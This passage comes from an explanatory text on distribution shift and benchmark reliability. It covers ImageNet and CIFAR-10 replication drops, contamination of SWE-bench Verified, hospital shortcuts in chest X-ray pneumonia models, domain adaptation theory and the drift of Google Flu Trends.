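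They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new photos by the 40-worker scores reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 ± 1.0 to 5.7 points. Those scores are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model that allows for the remaining noise reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

The exact figure depends on the method, since another standard correction, the jackknife, gives 4.6 points. It also depends on the new judgements, because Engstrom and colleagues note in the conference version that the original data contain too few to estimate the corrected accuracy properly. But when they repeated the matching on the original data with five workers' judgements per photo instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise caused it.

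The correction also weakens the argument from the slopes. In this analysis the ImageNet slope falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clearly above 1. There is still no sign of the diminishing returns that overfitting should cause.

Both teams agree that the new photos are harder for the models. Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to how Recht and colleagues selected the photos, so a more faithful copy would probably have produced a much smaller drop. This explanation does not change the errors the models made on the photos that Recht and colleagues collected.

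### Is IID reasonable for a well-curated dataset?

Theorists often assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) do so in their *Lecture notes* on Gaussian processes and feature learning, explicitly leaving distribution shift aside. One could defend this assumption as reasonable for a well-curated dataset.

A random split gives the training and test sets the same distribution, however oddly the data were curated. Recht and colleagues pooled the original CIFAR-10 images and split them again five times, holding out a different part each time. A VGG network with 93.6% accuracy on the original test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the new splits, but 84.9% on the newly collected images.

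Curating a test set doesn't ensure that accuracy on it predicts accuracy in use, and can make it a worse predictor. ImageNet's creators kept only photos that a convincing majority of workers accepted, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the confusing photos. People who use an image classifier don't filter their photos this way. In the two-kinds example, the model that scores 82% on the curated test set would be right on only 62% of the unfiltered candidates. A developer could curate both training and test data perfectly and still have no evidence about the model's accuracy on unfiltered photos.

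More careful curation doesn't remove the problem, because there is no single right amount of it. All three of the new ImageNet test sets have hand-checked labels, yet a model's error rate depends heavily on which one its developer uses. For the IID assumption to be reasonable in deployment too, the developer would have to filter the photos there in the same way, for example by sending doubtful ones to a person.

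### When the test reaches the training data

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers end up in the training data. It is a more direct problem than test reuse because the model can learn the answers themselves. Someone who tunes a model against a test score learns only a little from each attempt. An accuracy on 10,000 images, for example, has 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 13 bits of information.

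CIFAR-10 had a mild case from the start. Recht and colleagues judged about 800 of its 10,000 test images to be near-duplicates of training images, and most models got 99% to 100% of these right. For a model with 93% accuracy overall, the accuracy on the other images, a, satisfies

0.93 = 0.08 · 1.00 + 0.92 · a,

which gives a ≈ 92.4%. The duplicates therefore inflated the score by only 0.6 points and explain little of the 8-point drop.

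Language models train on so much public text that contamination is much harder to prevent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it had released in 2024, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. In each, a model is given a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and must fix the fault. Its code must pass hidden tests, many of which were written for the original programmer's solution.

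OpenAI found two defects. The first is that some tests are faulty. Its engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which is not in the description. In another, the original programmer had fixed three faults, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

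The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were hard. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

The second defect is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so given only the problem's ID number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen those problems, but it doesn't show how many problems each model had seen or how many points that added to its score, and OpenAI doesn't estimate the score gain.

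Faulty tests reject correct solutions, which lowers the score even if the model has never seen the problem. These are label errors, like the lawyers' mistakes in document review. Contamination raises the score and means the test is no longer independent of the model. It can also change how models rank, because some may have seen more of the problems than others.

The two defects also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that would reject other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the parameter had appeared in a later release of the software. Repairing the tests would remove the advantage such details give, but a model could still reproduce a memorized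 fix.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination, but it later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

Newly written problems avoid contamination at first, but, like the new ImageNet photos, they may differ in difficulty from the old ones. A lower score could mean that the old score was inflated or that the new problems are harder. Recht and colleagues suggest that the creators of a benchmark keep an extra test set from the original collection hidden for several years. If they choose it at random, it comes from the same population as the public test set, so a gap between the two scores would point to reuse or contamination. This works for photographs that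 the creators can keep private, but it would not work for SWE-bench Verified, because the original fixes were public before the benchmark existed.

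## Chest X-rays at a new hospital: optimal for the wrong population

Recht and colleagues accidentally changed the population they were trying to copy. A developer who trains a diagnostic model at one hospital and offers it to another knows the population will change, because hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and the way their doctors write reports.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured what this does to networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The reports indicated pneumonia in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained networks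 on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. For NIH and Mount Sinai, they kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same split so the networks could not score well by recognising patients.

They report accuracy as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

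| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons, a network scored lower at an outside hospital than on data like its training data, by a statistically significant margin. The largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, was for the network trained on both hospitals.

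That network did no worse in Indiana than at Mount Sinai, where it had trained. Its pooled AUC of 0.931 is far higher than its AUC at either training hospital alone. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pool but 20% of the other X-rays, so in nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. The published scores imply that the network ranked at least about 98% of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

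This advantage disappears within a single hospital. When the researchers set the cut-off to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pool and 77% of those in Indiana. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, asks developers to report results by site as well as pooled averages. Results by site would have revealed the problem here even without the Indiana data.

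### Why the best model for the pool uses the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

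Suppose the clinical signs in an image are L times as likely with pneumonia as without, at either hospital. If the image also reveals the hospital, Bayes' rule gives

odds of pneumonia = L · (odds of pneumonia at that hospital).

With L = 5, the probability of pneumonia is 72% at Mount Sinai and 6% at NIH. The Bayes optimal model for the pool therefore scores the same clinical signs very differently depending on the hospital. A doctor who knew how common pneumonia was at each hospital would do the same.

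In Indiana, the correct probability for these signs is about 5%. If an Indiana X-ray looks like one from Mount Sinai, perhaps because of the scanner, the model may still output 72%. If all Indiana X-rays resembled Mount Sinai's equally, every score would be too high but the ranking of patients would not change. The ranking gets worse when the resemblance varies between patients for reasons unrelated to pneumonia.

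People call a feature like this a shortcut. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a core feature always determines the answer and a second feature agrees with the answer only some of the time, at a rate that varies from place to place. A network may rely on the second feature because it is easier to learn. It then makes avoidable mistakes on the training population, and a held-out test set would show them.

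The X-ray case is harder because the clinical signs are imperfect too. Suppose half of patients have pneumonia, the clinical sign is right 80% of the time, the hospital sign is right 90% of the time, and the two err independently. When they conflict, the optimal model follows the hospital sign, so its error rate is 10%. At a new hospital where that sign is no better than a coin toss, the model's error rate rises to 50%, while a model that used only the clinical sign would have an error rate of 20%. A random test set from the original pool can't reveal this problem, because relying on the hospital sign reduces error on that pool.

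Testing on a whole hospital left out of training can expose this problem. Here, as with the regression tasks, the sample size is the number of hospitals rather than the number of X-rays. Zech and colleagues had over 150,000 X-rays for training and internal testing, but they came from only two hospitals.

Shortcuts also exist within a single hospital. A network identified without error whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, or the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the images.

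Some shortcuts would even pass a test at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. This shortcut may work at every hospital whose records include treated patients, but it is useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

### Changing the rates on purpose

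To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The "hospital alone" column below gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the patient's hospital, calculated from the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals.

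| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network on the pool | Network in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on the pool and lower in Indiana. When the pooled hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the two scores were almost the same. The gap was statistically significant in all four sets with unequal rates. The decline in the Indiana scores is less certain, because only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and each score there has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way.

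The experiment also suggests that developers could fix the problem by balancing the training data so that the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis. To do this, they must know about the shortcut and have recorded it. Balancing by hospital would not have corrected for the two departments at Mount Sinai. Zhao describes methods for finding features whose relation to the answer stays the same across training sites, but these too can reject a shortcut only if its relation to the answer differs between those sites.

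### Weighting the training cases

Other repairs start from an assumption about what stayed the same. Under covariate shift, only the frequency of each input changes. Let p(x) be the density of inputs in training and q(x) their density in use. Then the risk in use is

R_q(f) = ∫ q(x) · E[loss | x] dx = ∫ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · E[loss | x] dx.

The right-hand side is an average over the training population in which each case has weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A developer can therefore estimate the risk in use from labelled training cases, or train a model to minimise it, by weighting each case by w(x), a method called importance weighting.

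Reweighting the training cases would help the straight line from the height example, which predicted 1.31 for people 190 cm tall. Suppose we want to use the line only on people at least that tall. They make up 1.6% of the training population, so each gets a weight of about 62 and everyone else gets zero. The refitted line is close to 1 for all of them, as it should be. But only about 160 of 10,000 training cases still have any weight.

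*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes an error bound for importance weighting that depends on the training sample size, the complexity of the classifier and the Rényi divergence between the populations. One version of that divergence is the logarithm of the average squared weight, so it measures how uneven the weights are. The bound assumes that the answer's distribution given the input is the same in both places. Weighting also requires every input that occurs in use to have some chance of occurring in training. It also requires estimating w(x), which is hard for inputs as complex as images.

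Weighting would be close to hopeless for the Indiana X-rays. The hospital-identifying network recognised 95.6% of them and misplaced only 14 of the 30,450 test X-rays from the other two hospitals. Even if it labelled all 14 as Indiana's, those images would need about 96% of the weighted pool's total weight to match the Indiana X-rays. Weighting can't repair the problem because the hospitals are so easy to tell apart, which is also why the shortcut is possible.

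The assumption that similar images get the same labels at every hospital is also doubtful. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. This difference in labeling, a form of concept shift, may explain part of the difference in pneumonia rates.

### Rescaling for new class shares

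Label shift changes the share of each answer from p(y) to q(y) but leaves p(x | y) as it was. By Bayes' rule, the old probability p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y), and the new one is proportional to p(x | y) · q(y). Dividing one by the other gives

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y).

To correct a model without retraining it, we multiply each probability it outputs by the new share of that answer divided by the old share, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

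In the height example, suppose the shares change from 70% men and 30% women to the reverse. The odds that someone is a man are then multiplied by (0.3/0.7) / (0.7/0.3) = 9/49. A person 170 cm tall goes from a 79% chance of being a man to 40%. The log-odds become

ln(0.3/0.7) + (15/49) · (x − 168.5),

which is zero at x = 168.5 + (49/15) · ln(7/3) ≈ 171.3 cm. The correction therefore moves the threshold from 165.7 cm to the optimum for the new population and lowers the error from 19.6% to 12.5%.

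We can estimate the new shares of men and women without new labels. The old rule classifies 92.9% of men and 25.0% of women as men. If π is the new share of men, the rule will classify 0.929π + 0.250(1 − π) of all people as men. If we observe 45.4%, we estimate that π is 30%.

The method can increase the error if the shift is of another kind. Suppose the shares stay at 70% and 30% but everyone is 7 cm taller. The old rule classifies 88% of people as men, from which we would wrongly infer that 93% are men. The correction would lower the threshold to 159.9 cm, when it should rise to 172.7 cm. This would raise the error from 19.3% to 26.3%.

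Adjusting a model trained only at Mount Sinai to Indiana's pneumonia rate means dividing its predicted odds by about 51. The image with a 72% chance of pneumonia drops to 5%, which is right if the label-shift assumption holds. But dividing all the odds by the same number leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so the AUC in Indiana does not change. Rescaling can therefore correct probabilities and thresholds, but not ranking errors caused by a shortcut.

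### A bound on error in a new population

A well-known result by Ben-David and colleagues (2010) covers shifts more generally. Let S be the training population (the "source") and T the population in use (the "target"), and let f be a model from a class H that answers yes or no. Then

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ.

R_S(f) is the model's error on the training population, which an ordinary test set can estimate.

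The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of inputs are, based on how often models in H disagree on them. For any two models g and g′ in H, the rate of disagreement on S may differ from the rate on T, and ½ · d(S, T) is the largest such difference over all pairs. Estimating it requires inputs from the new population but no labels.

The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_S(g) + R_T(g) over all models g in the class. If it is large, no model in the class has low risk on both populations. Estimating λ requires labels from the new population, which the developer usually lacks.

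The proof uses two facts that *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) sets out as lemmas. Disagreement rates obey the triangle inequality, and moving from S to T changes the disagreement between two models by at most ½ · d(S, T). Let g* be the model that achieves λ. Then

R_T(f) ≤ R_T(g*) + Pr_T(f ≠ g*)
≤ R_T(g*) + Pr_S(f ≠ g*) + ½ · d(S, T)
≤ R_T(g*) + R_S(f) + R_S(g*) + ½ · d(S, T),

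and R_S(g*) + R_T(g*) is λ.

We can compute every term when both class means rise by 7 cm and H contains all height thresholds. The old rule's original error is 0.125, half the divergence is 0.284 and λ is 0.297. The bound is therefore 0.71, whereas the true error is 0.193. The bound is correct but higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss, so it is more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for certifying a model.

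One popular method, which Zhao describes, tries to shrink the divergence by training a network so that its internal representation of an image does not reveal where the image came from. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a smaller divergence is not enough when no model has a low error on both populations. This can happen when hospitals have different disease rates. If the representation has the same distribution at Mount Sinai and in Indiana, any classifier that uses it must report pneumonia equally often at both. The true rates are 34.2% and 1.0%, so the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33.2 points. Hiding the hospital completely would therefore remove the divergence but raise λ to at least 0.332.

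### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No learning method can do without such assumptions, as the mirror-image argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem shows. Suppose a set A of inputs never occurs in training but makes up 40% of cases in use. A learner gets the same training data, and so produces the same model, in two worlds that differ only in having opposite answers on A. The model's errors on A in the two worlds add up to 40 percentage points, so in at least one world they raise its error rate by 20 points or more.

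We can't tell from unlabelled inputs from the new population whether the correct answers have changed, because the inputs could be the same either way. This holds even when every input also occurs in training.

Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, prove a version of this for detecting instability in physical systems such as power grids. The operator has records of conditions, such as electricity demand, and of how the grid behaved during a safe period. Later the operator sees only new conditions and must judge whether the chance of instability exceeds a limit, say 10%. Suppose more than 10% of the new conditions are of a kind that never occurred in the safe period. Two grids could then behave identically under the old conditions, while under the unseen kind one stays stable and the other always fails. Any alarm based on these data is equally likely to go off for both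 grids, so if it goes off for the safe one at most 10% of the time, it also detects the dangerous one at most 10% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming something close to label shift. Their network compresses each set of conditions into a few numbers. They assume that the distribution of these numbers stays the same within the stable cases and within the unstable cases, and that only the share of unstable cases changes. On a power-grid benchmark, their test raised a false alarm 10% of the time and missed 1% of real problems. They varied only the share of unstable cases in that experiment, so the assumption was true by construction. In simulations of a spring and a pendulum, where they changed the conditions themselves, the false alarm rates were 14% and 13%, above the intended 10%.

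A hospital can still measure a model as the lawyers did, by labelling a random sample of its own X-rays, but the sample must be large when only 1% of patients have pneumonia.

### When matching the training data is not best

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that, for a learner with limited computing time, the best training data do not always come from exactly the population on which the model will be used. Earlier work had found cases where mismatched training data helped a particular learning method, but a better method might have removed the advantage. The 2025 result holds even when each training distribution is paired with the best efficient method for it, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

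The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. They can be used to build a family of yes-or-no functions on strings of n bits, each with a secret n-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but to an efficient learner without it, the answers look like coin tosses.

Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function on just n special inputs, so that the answers to those inputs together give the key. Suppose n is 100 and all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs are equally common in use. A learner that trains on that distribution will almost never see a special input, and as n grows, its accuracy on new inputs cannot stay above 50% by any fixed margin. A learner that trains only on the special inputs needs about 520 random examples, on average, to see all 100 of them. It can then work out the key and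 answer every input correctly.

The obstacle is computing time. With unlimited time, a learner could find the right function from a modest number of matched examples by checking every possible key. Pérez-Guijarro notes that the construction relies on some examples being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. The lawyers hand-picked training emails for a similar reason, since a random sample contained so few relevant ones. Neither case justifies mismatched test data, because the aim is still low error on the population in use.

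### Medical models at new sites

Later studies mostly find lower scores at new hospitals, but the size of the drop varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies, all of which found lower performance on outside data. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% across hospitals, and the AUC of a model for prostate scans fell from 0.95 to 0.91. A third model, tested on older trauma patients, correctly cleared 70% of healthy cases, down from 94%. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer* cites a model whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

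Some models still perform well on outside data. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports AUCs of 0.956 to 0.963 for its neural networks on one such dataset, for predictions with no lead time. Results were worse at another site and for predictions 72 hours ahead, where one network had an AUC of only 0.631.

A model can also fail on patients from a hospital that was in its training data. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* tested 41 models that outline brain tumours at 32 institutions on six continents. Most models did well at most sites, but the top-ranked one failed on some cases, both at institutions it had trained on and at new ones.

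Many developers never run such a test. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies used outside data. It also warns that teams with better models may be more willing to run the test, in which case the published drops in performance would understate the problem.

Moving to a new hospital usually changes several things at once, so it is hard to say which kind of shift is most common. *Integrating Genomics, Radiomics, and Pathomics in Oncology* lists differences in patients, scanning protocols, scanners, tissue staining and image processing. Under pure label shift, sick patients look like the sick patients in training and healthy patients look like the healthy ones, so the AUC and the share of healthy patients that a fixed rule correctly labels healthy should change only by chance. Disease rates clearly differ between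 hospitals, but they can't by themselves explain the larger drops in the scores above, so rescaling for new class shares would not have been enough.

Similar drops can occur within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The model's AUC was 0.76 on the set ending in February 2021 and 0.67 on the set ending in January 2022.

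## Google Flu Trends: dependent data and a changing world

The COVID-19 model became less accurate even though it was used at the same hospital. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity in the United States from Google searches, had the same problem over a longer period. Google launched it in November 2008 and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

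The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, collects reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness. It publishes the figures with a delay of one to two weeks. Google wanted to estimate the same figures within about a day.

### From 50 million searches to 45

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built the model. They started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the country. They also had CDC figures for nine regions in 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007, or 1,152 data points. For every search and region they fitted

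logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is that search's share of all searches in the region, ε is the error and logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. They fitted each model on 96 of the weeks, measured its correlation with the CDC figures in the other 32, and did this four times with different weeks. They then ranked the searches by their average correlation across the regions.

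Adding up the top 45 searches gave the best fit. All 45 concerned flu, related illnesses, complications or remedies. Nineteen of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu. The 81st was "oscar nominations", and others were about high school basketball, which is played during flu season. The final model used the combined share of the 45 searches as Q, with the same two coefficients for every region.

Google Flu Trends' estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures it was fitted to, and 0.97 with those for 42 later weeks, up to May 2008. Ginsberg and colleagues had not used those later weeks in any earlier step, so this was a proper held-out test by the usual standards. They also warned that searches by worried but healthy people could inflate the estimates in a pandemic.

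### The misses

In spring 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States, and the model barely registered it. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the estimates with the national CDC figures:

| Outbreak | Model | Estimated peak | CDC peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 1.5% | 2.7% |
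| Autumn 2009 | Updated | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Winter 2012–13 | Updated | 10.6% | 6.1% |

Google released the updated model in September 2009, after fitting it to data that included the first wave. It tracked the second wave well, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. It also put the 2012–13 peak three weeks late. Google then announced another redesign, which *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes.

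The errors were hard to see in the correlations. In 2012–13 the estimates still explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC figures (R² = 0.90). Correlation ignores scale, so even a model that doubles every figure correlates perfectly with the true values.

Correlations over a few months are also unstable. For the spring 2009 wave, Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91. For the same wave, Cook and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, report a correlation of 0.29, or an R² of 0.08. Their analysis period started about a month earlier and left out two weeks when news coverage was intense, which probably explains much of the difference.

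### How much 128 weeks are worth

If flu is unusually common this week, it will probably be common next week too, so the second week adds little new information. A simple model of this is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each week's deviation from the long-run average is r times the previous week's deviation plus fresh noise. Weeks that are k apart then have correlation rᵏ, and the variance of an average over n weeks is

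(σ²/n) · [1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/n) · rᵏ] ≈ (σ²/n) · (1 + r)/(1 − r),

where the sum runs over gaps from 1 to n − 1. The average is therefore about as precise as one from

n · (1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent weeks. This is the effective sample size. If we assume that r is 0.9, the 128 weeks are worth 128 × 0.1/1.9, or about 7. They actually came from four flu seasons with gaps between them, but treating the seasons as independent only raises the number to about 9.

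The nine regions add little independent information because flu tends to rise and fall in all of them together. Suppose any two regions have a correlation of 0.8 in the same week. By the formula for Hennig's correlated measurements, the nine regions are then equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent ones. If the two kinds of correlation multiply, the 1,152 data points are equivalent to about 8 independent ones for estimating the overall average.

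The effective sample size depends on what we want to estimate. For the correlation between two unrelated series, each with a week-to-week autocorrelation of r = 0.9, it is about n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²), or 13 when n = 128. The best of 50 million unrelated searches would reach a correlation of about 0.46 by luck if there were 128 independent weeks, but would exceed 0.9 if there were only 13.

Ginsberg and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring a search to do well in all nine regions, although the regions are too similar to count as nine independent tests. The score of 0.97 on later weeks is evidence against luck, since a lucky match would probably have failed in a new season. It is weaker evidence against searches that only follow the winter, because those would have kept working until flu arrived in spring.

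### Learning from dependent cases

Learning theory can handle dependence that fades with time, a requirement made precise by a mixing condition. Let β(g) be the largest error we could make in any event's probability by treating the past as independent of everything more than g weeks ahead. The series is mixing in this sense if β(g) goes to zero as the gap g grows.

A standard proof method is to cut the series into blocks and keep every other one. Because the discarded blocks separate the kept ones, treating the m kept blocks as independent adds at most (m − 1) · β(g) to the probability that the guarantee fails. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the block averages.

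With 128 weeks and blocks of eight, we keep eight blocks. Before adding the extra term, the 95% margin for a loss between 0 and 1 is 48 percentage points, compared with 12 points for 128 independent weeks. The extra term isn't negligible. If r is 0.9, the last week of one kept block and the first week of the next still have a correlation of 0.39. Longer gaps would reduce this correlation but leave fewer blocks.

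Sandrić (2025), in *Rademacher Learning Rates for Iterated Random Functions*, proves a guarantee that does not use blocks. Each case is a function of the previous case and a fresh random input. The main condition is that if two copies of the process start from different cases but receive the same random input, the distance between them shrinks on average by a factor ℓ < 1 at every step. For losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the cases do, a model that minimises empirical risk to within ε then satisfies

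excess risk over the best in the class < 4 · complexity + 2 · ℓⁿ · W + 4ε

with probability at least 1 − 2 · exp(−2ε²n(1 − ℓ)²). The complexity term measures how well models in the class can match random noise. W is the distance between the starting distribution and the one the process settles into, and the population risk is for that long-run distribution.

For IID data, ℓ = 0 and the exponent contains the full n. With ℓ = 0.9, the exponent contains n(1 − ℓ)² instead, so 128 weeks count as 1.3. This is much lower than the earlier figure of 7 because the bound has to hold in the worst case, whereas the earlier formula approximates the variance of one average.

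These results cover dependent data, but they still need a stable long-run population. More years of data would make up for the correlation between neighbouring weeks, but would not help if the relation between searches and flu had changed in the meantime.

### How the searches changed

Carnegie Mellon lecture notes on failures in data mining use Google Flu Trends as an example of concept drift, another name for concept shift.

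Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, examined which searches had changed in 2009. Searches for flu complications, including the misspelled "pnumonia", made up 42% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected from the CDC figures, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the figures closely. The updated model used about 160 searches instead of about 40, and complications made up only 6% of its volume.

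The reason for the change is less clear. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may search differently when they catch flu in warm weather, or that the new strain led to different searches. The CDC figures may have shifted too, because people with mild symptoms apparently saw a doctor more readily in the first weeks.

Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it reported suggesting additional searches to users, and in 2012 it reported showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Either change could increase flu-related searches without an increase in flu. If β₁ is 1, an 83% increase in the odds of a flu-related search raises the estimate from 6.1% to 10.6%. Google made these changes for its users, so this case differs from one in which a model's own output changes its data.

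News coverage may also have added searches in the winter of 2012–13, but the estimates had been too high since 2011. Google never disclosed the full list of searches, as Olson and colleagues point out, so it is hard to determine how much each cause contributed.

From 2011 to 2013, a simple forecast from the CDC's own delayed figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. The correlation between weeks, which makes a sample less informative, also makes the next week easier to predict. Combining the two sources and correcting for Google's recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23 points, so the searches still contained useful information even though the fixed formula had stopped working.

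### Random splits and later data

If we hold out a random quarter of the weeks for testing, about 94% of the held-out weeks have at least one adjacent week in the training set. A model can then do well by interpolating between nearby weeks. In an autoregressive series with r = 0.9, the weeks on either side of a missing week explain 90% of its variance, while a forecaster whose latest figure is two weeks old can explain only 66%.

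A random split can also overstate the accuracy of a model that doesn't use neighbouring weeks as inputs. The held-out weeks belong to the same epidemics and news cycles as the training weeks, so a search that happened to follow one winter's epidemic will also match the held-out weeks from that winter. Ginsberg and colleagues don't say whether they chose their groups of 32 weeks at random or in consecutive runs. Either way, cross-validation within one dataset cannot detect a change that comes after the period it covers, a point made in Carnegie Mellon University's notes.

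Testing on later weeks, as Seldin suggests for dated data, is better because the test includes some drift. Ginsberg and colleagues tested their model this way, and it still failed a year later.

The 42 test weeks covered only one flu season. By the autoregressive formula, with r = 0.9, they carry about as much information as two or three independent weeks. The high correlation showed that the model could handle another ordinary winter, but it gave little evidence of how the model would perform in a spring pandemic. When Olson and colleagues extended the comparison to August 2009, the national R² fell from 0.91 in the fitting period to 0.64 in later use, and the R² for New York fell from 0.89 to 0.03.

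A developer can repeat the test by training on the data up to each season and testing on the next. The sample size for yearly changes is then the number of seasons tested. Ten successes in a row would still be consistent with a 26% chance of failure each season, by the calculation the lawyers used for rejected documents. Even this calculation requires the seasons to be independent and future seasons to resemble past ones.

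### What a test of IID can detect

Someone with the flu data could also test the IID hypothesis directly. *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* uses the fact that the order of IID cases carries no information, so cases close together should be no more alike than cases far apart.

The user chooses a function h(xᵢ, xⱼ) that measures how similar two cases are. The test adds up the similarities of all pairs that are at most a fraction t of the sequence apart:

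U(t) = [1/(n² − n)] · Σ h(xᵢ, xⱼ), over pairs with 0 < |i − j| ≤ nt.

If u(t) is the share of all pairs within that distance, the test statistic is

T = √n · max |U(t) − u(t) · U(1)|,

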